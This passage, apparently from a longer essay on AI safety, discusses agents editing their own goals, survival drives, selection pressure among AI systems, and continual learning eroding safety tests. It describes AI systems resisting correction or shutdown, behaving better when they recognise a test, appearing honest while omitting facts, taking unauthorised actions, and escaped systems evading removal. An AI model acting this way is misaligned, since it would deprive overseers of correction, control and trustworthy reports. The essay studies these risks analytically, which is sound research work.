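The argument works only if the program judges the edit by the edited rule. The edit looks bad under the original rule, because a program that takes one step and leaves the blocks out of order scores −1 instead of 98. A program that judges by the original rule therefore has no reason to make the edit, just as a novelist who wants to finish her book has no reason to take a pill that would make her content with blank pages.

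Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would make such an edit. They distinguish three types of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes in itself.
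- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and foresees how its changed self would act.

They imagine a chess-playing agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. The agent discounts the future, so each step counts for a fraction *γ* of the step before. If *γ* is 0.9, a steady reward of *c* per step is worth *c*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*c*, in total. Suppose good play earns 0.5 per step on average, and the agent would play carelessly after the edit and earn 0.1.

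| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Leaves its goal alone |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in general. A realistic agent that starts out choosing the best actions will change itself only in ways that leave its actions equally good by its original goal, for example by making its code faster. It needs no protection against changes that would make its actions worse by that goal, because it has no reason to make them.

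So Menezes's conclusion holds for hedonistic agents at most, and even they might not become inert. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step may act to keep the steps coming. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent and warn that it could be hard to stop. They also think a hedonistic agent might be indifferent to shutdown, and they don't say which outcome to expect. Menezes avoids the question by making the reward infinite, so that the agent has nothing to gain from another moment.

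The theorem about realistic agents makes the strong assumptions that the agent plans perfectly and knows exactly how each change would affect its later behaviour. Such an agent could still cheat by altering the chess program that sends its rewards, without changing its own goal. Today's language models also have no separate utility function to edit, because training has spread their tendencies through the weights. The theorem shows that intelligence alone does not lead to Menezes's edit, but it can't be used to predict how a real model would behave.

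If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it would resist correction, because a corrected agent would serve the old goal badly. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it might prefer to change itself so that it stops learning them. A designed mind could therefore freeze its own goals and defend them, even though nothing in it evolved.

The same reasoning may extend to survival. Staying alive is useful for almost any goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking ability and motivation are connected. Everitt's model does not rebut this objection, because it assumes that the agent maximises a utility function.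 But Menezes makes the same assumption, so he cannot claim that only evolved minds would have a drive to persist.

### Selection among AI systems

A population of AI systems might evolve even if no single system does. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour systems that spread and persist. He compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so embedded in a business's daily work that removing it would be costly. Suppose companies start with equal numbers of both kinds, none of which wants to survive, and each year drop a fifth of the first kind and a tenth of the second. After ten years, about 76% of the remaining systems are of the embedded kind.

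Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whatever their intentions. He expects the same pressure to weaken moral limits, because a company that tells its agent not to break the law gives it fewer options than a rival that tells its agent not to get caught.

He bases his case on three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

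| Condition | How AI systems meet it | Where the match is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Users adapt models to different goals and tasks | Copies of one frozen model are identical |
| Retention | New models reuse earlier code, data and designs | Developers can also redesign a large part at once |
| Differential fitness | Popular systems spread, and rivals imitate them | People decide what spreads, and may prefer obedient systems |

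Freezing a model's weights does not remove any of these conditions, because a lineage of models can evolve while each model stays fixed. Hendrycks says retention does not require copying, since one generation can imitate another. Retention by imitation would make the process selectionist but not necessarily Darwinian in the strict sense. But developers often copy a model and adapt the copies, which is closer to the strict sense.

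The conditions, however, are easy to meet. Hendrycks supports them with the Price equation, which applies equally well to choosing a radio station. They imply that some kinds of system will become more common, but not that the selfish ones will. Hendrycks writes that only the intensity of the pressure is in doubt, and he expects it to be high if AI systems are varied, change rapidly and compete fiercely. But the direction of the pressure matters as much as its intensity. If buyers avoided systems that were hard to remove, the calculation about entangled systems would have the opposite result.

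In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Boudry and Friederich mainly object that people direct AI development. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow freely from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which animals breed and can favour docile ones. On this view, even ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless machines. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

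Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of patterns that copy themselves in the brain, think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Boudry summarises their objections and replies to them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. They argue that farmers select animals for traits that do not affect how easy the animals are to control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control animals only because people have more of that ability. They add that when a model's weights are public, anyone can copy and modify it, so no breeder is in charge. And if self-replicating systems ever escaped, imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

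Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred crops and dogs without any central control. This is a fair reply, because having many breeders is different from having none. He also points out that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is less convincing, because a chess program can only choose moves, and playing better gives it no influence over the people who run it. He accepts that some systems will probably go feral one day, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

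Hendrycks also points out that domestication is limited because people can select only for what they notice. If they reward answers that seem right, they may favour a model that tells them what they expect to hear. Developers may not notice when a model leaves out an inconvenient fact, which is harder to spot than a dog biting. So even with complete control over which systems spread, people could select for honesty and get models that only appear honest.

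Because the pressure comes from competition, Hendrycks doubts that giving one system good aims would be enough. He suggests building constraints and an artificial conscience into AI systems, helping cooperative systems band together against dangerous ones, and persuading companies and governments to compete less.

### What a test of a frozen model guarantees

A test of a frozen model stays relevant for as long as people use the model, because its weights don't change. Suppose testers run 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios and find no serious failure. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If real use resembles the scenarios, that bound will still hold in a year.

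The guarantee is useful, but a rate just below 3 in 10,000 would still mean nearly 30,000 serious failures in 100 million conversations. The rate could also be higher if real use differs from the tests, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

A model that learns during use loses much of this guarantee. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for testing models and for training them to have the right aims assume a single fixed model. If a company released a new version every two hours, about as often as Cursor does with its coding assistant, by the end of a three-day test the model in use would be 36 versions newer than the one tested.

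New training can damage a model's safe behaviour because the same weights hold its skills and its habit of refusing harmful requests, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a subtler danger. A model might keep its rule against helping with deception but apply it to fewer cases, for example because it has learned to think of a misleading advertisement as ordinary marketing.

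*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports measurements of some of this drift in models trained further on new tasks. The examples that changed the weights most did the most damage to safe behaviour and moved the models back towards their state before safety training. Leaving those examples out preserved much more of the safe behaviour, and the models still performed competitively on the new tasks. Developers can therefore reduce the drift, at least when they choose the training examples, but they have less choice when a system learns from whatever it encounters in use.

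### How aims could change at work

The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, published in June 2026, describes three ways a learning system's aims could change after release. First, the job may reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an AI system that learns on the job might do the same. Second, the system may reflect on its aims. A system meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these conflict, and may respond by ranking one above the others. Third, systems that share a memory could pass their aims on to one another. The post argues mostly by analogy, so these are possibilities to test for rather than established effects.

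The last two can happen without any change to the weights, because a frozen model and its copies can carry conclusions forward in their notes. Suppose the housing association's repairs system notes in April that tenants tend to exaggerate leaks. By November it might be treating urgent reports as routine, even though its weights haven't changed since it passed the tests in January. Testers could write practice notes of the same length, but they could hardly reproduce the months of events that led to the real ones.

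Notes do have the advantage that people can read them. A supervisor or another model can find the sentence about exaggeration and delete it. According to the post, learning is much safer when people can read what a system has learned and the system cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version they tested. The drawback is that a system is easier to copy when its character is in a few text files than when it is in the weights.

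| Arrangement | Does the test before release still apply? | How can people undo a bad change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed, no lasting notes | Yes, for similar inputs | No change lasts beyond the session |
| Weights fixed, readable notes | Partly, because the notes affect behaviour | Correct or delete the notes |
| Weights updated, each version tested before use | Yes, until the next version | Go back to an earlier version |
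| Weights updated continuously | Less and less as the system changes | Go back, and lose what it has learned since |

According to the post, companies might combine the last two arrangements by keeping a continuously learning system mostly for their own research and releasing tested snapshots of it to the public. Customers would get the benefits of freezing, but tests of the snapshots would reveal little about how the internal system had changed since.

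### When the frozen aims are bad

Freezing a model's weights preserves any bad aims it has, as well as the good ones. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, some of them during evaluations, when a model's weights are normally fixed. A frozen model with a bad aim can pursue it using the tools and notes it has, or pass it on to a successor it helps build.

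A learning system may even be easier to repair. If it misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developers could retrain it quickly, whereas a frozen model keeps the fault until they replace it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests that an honest system could explain its past actions better if it remembered them. But according to the post, a method that teaches new skills well may not be as good at correcting aims.

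Some researchers want to give learning systems part of the stability of frozen ones. One proposal is to retrain a system's character briefly every day before it resumes work. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* looks for ways to make a model's character hard to override, even by retraining its weights directly. Such resistance would protect good aims from a bad job or a malicious user, but it would also make mistaken aims harder to correct, which is the problem Everitt and colleagues found in their realistic agents.
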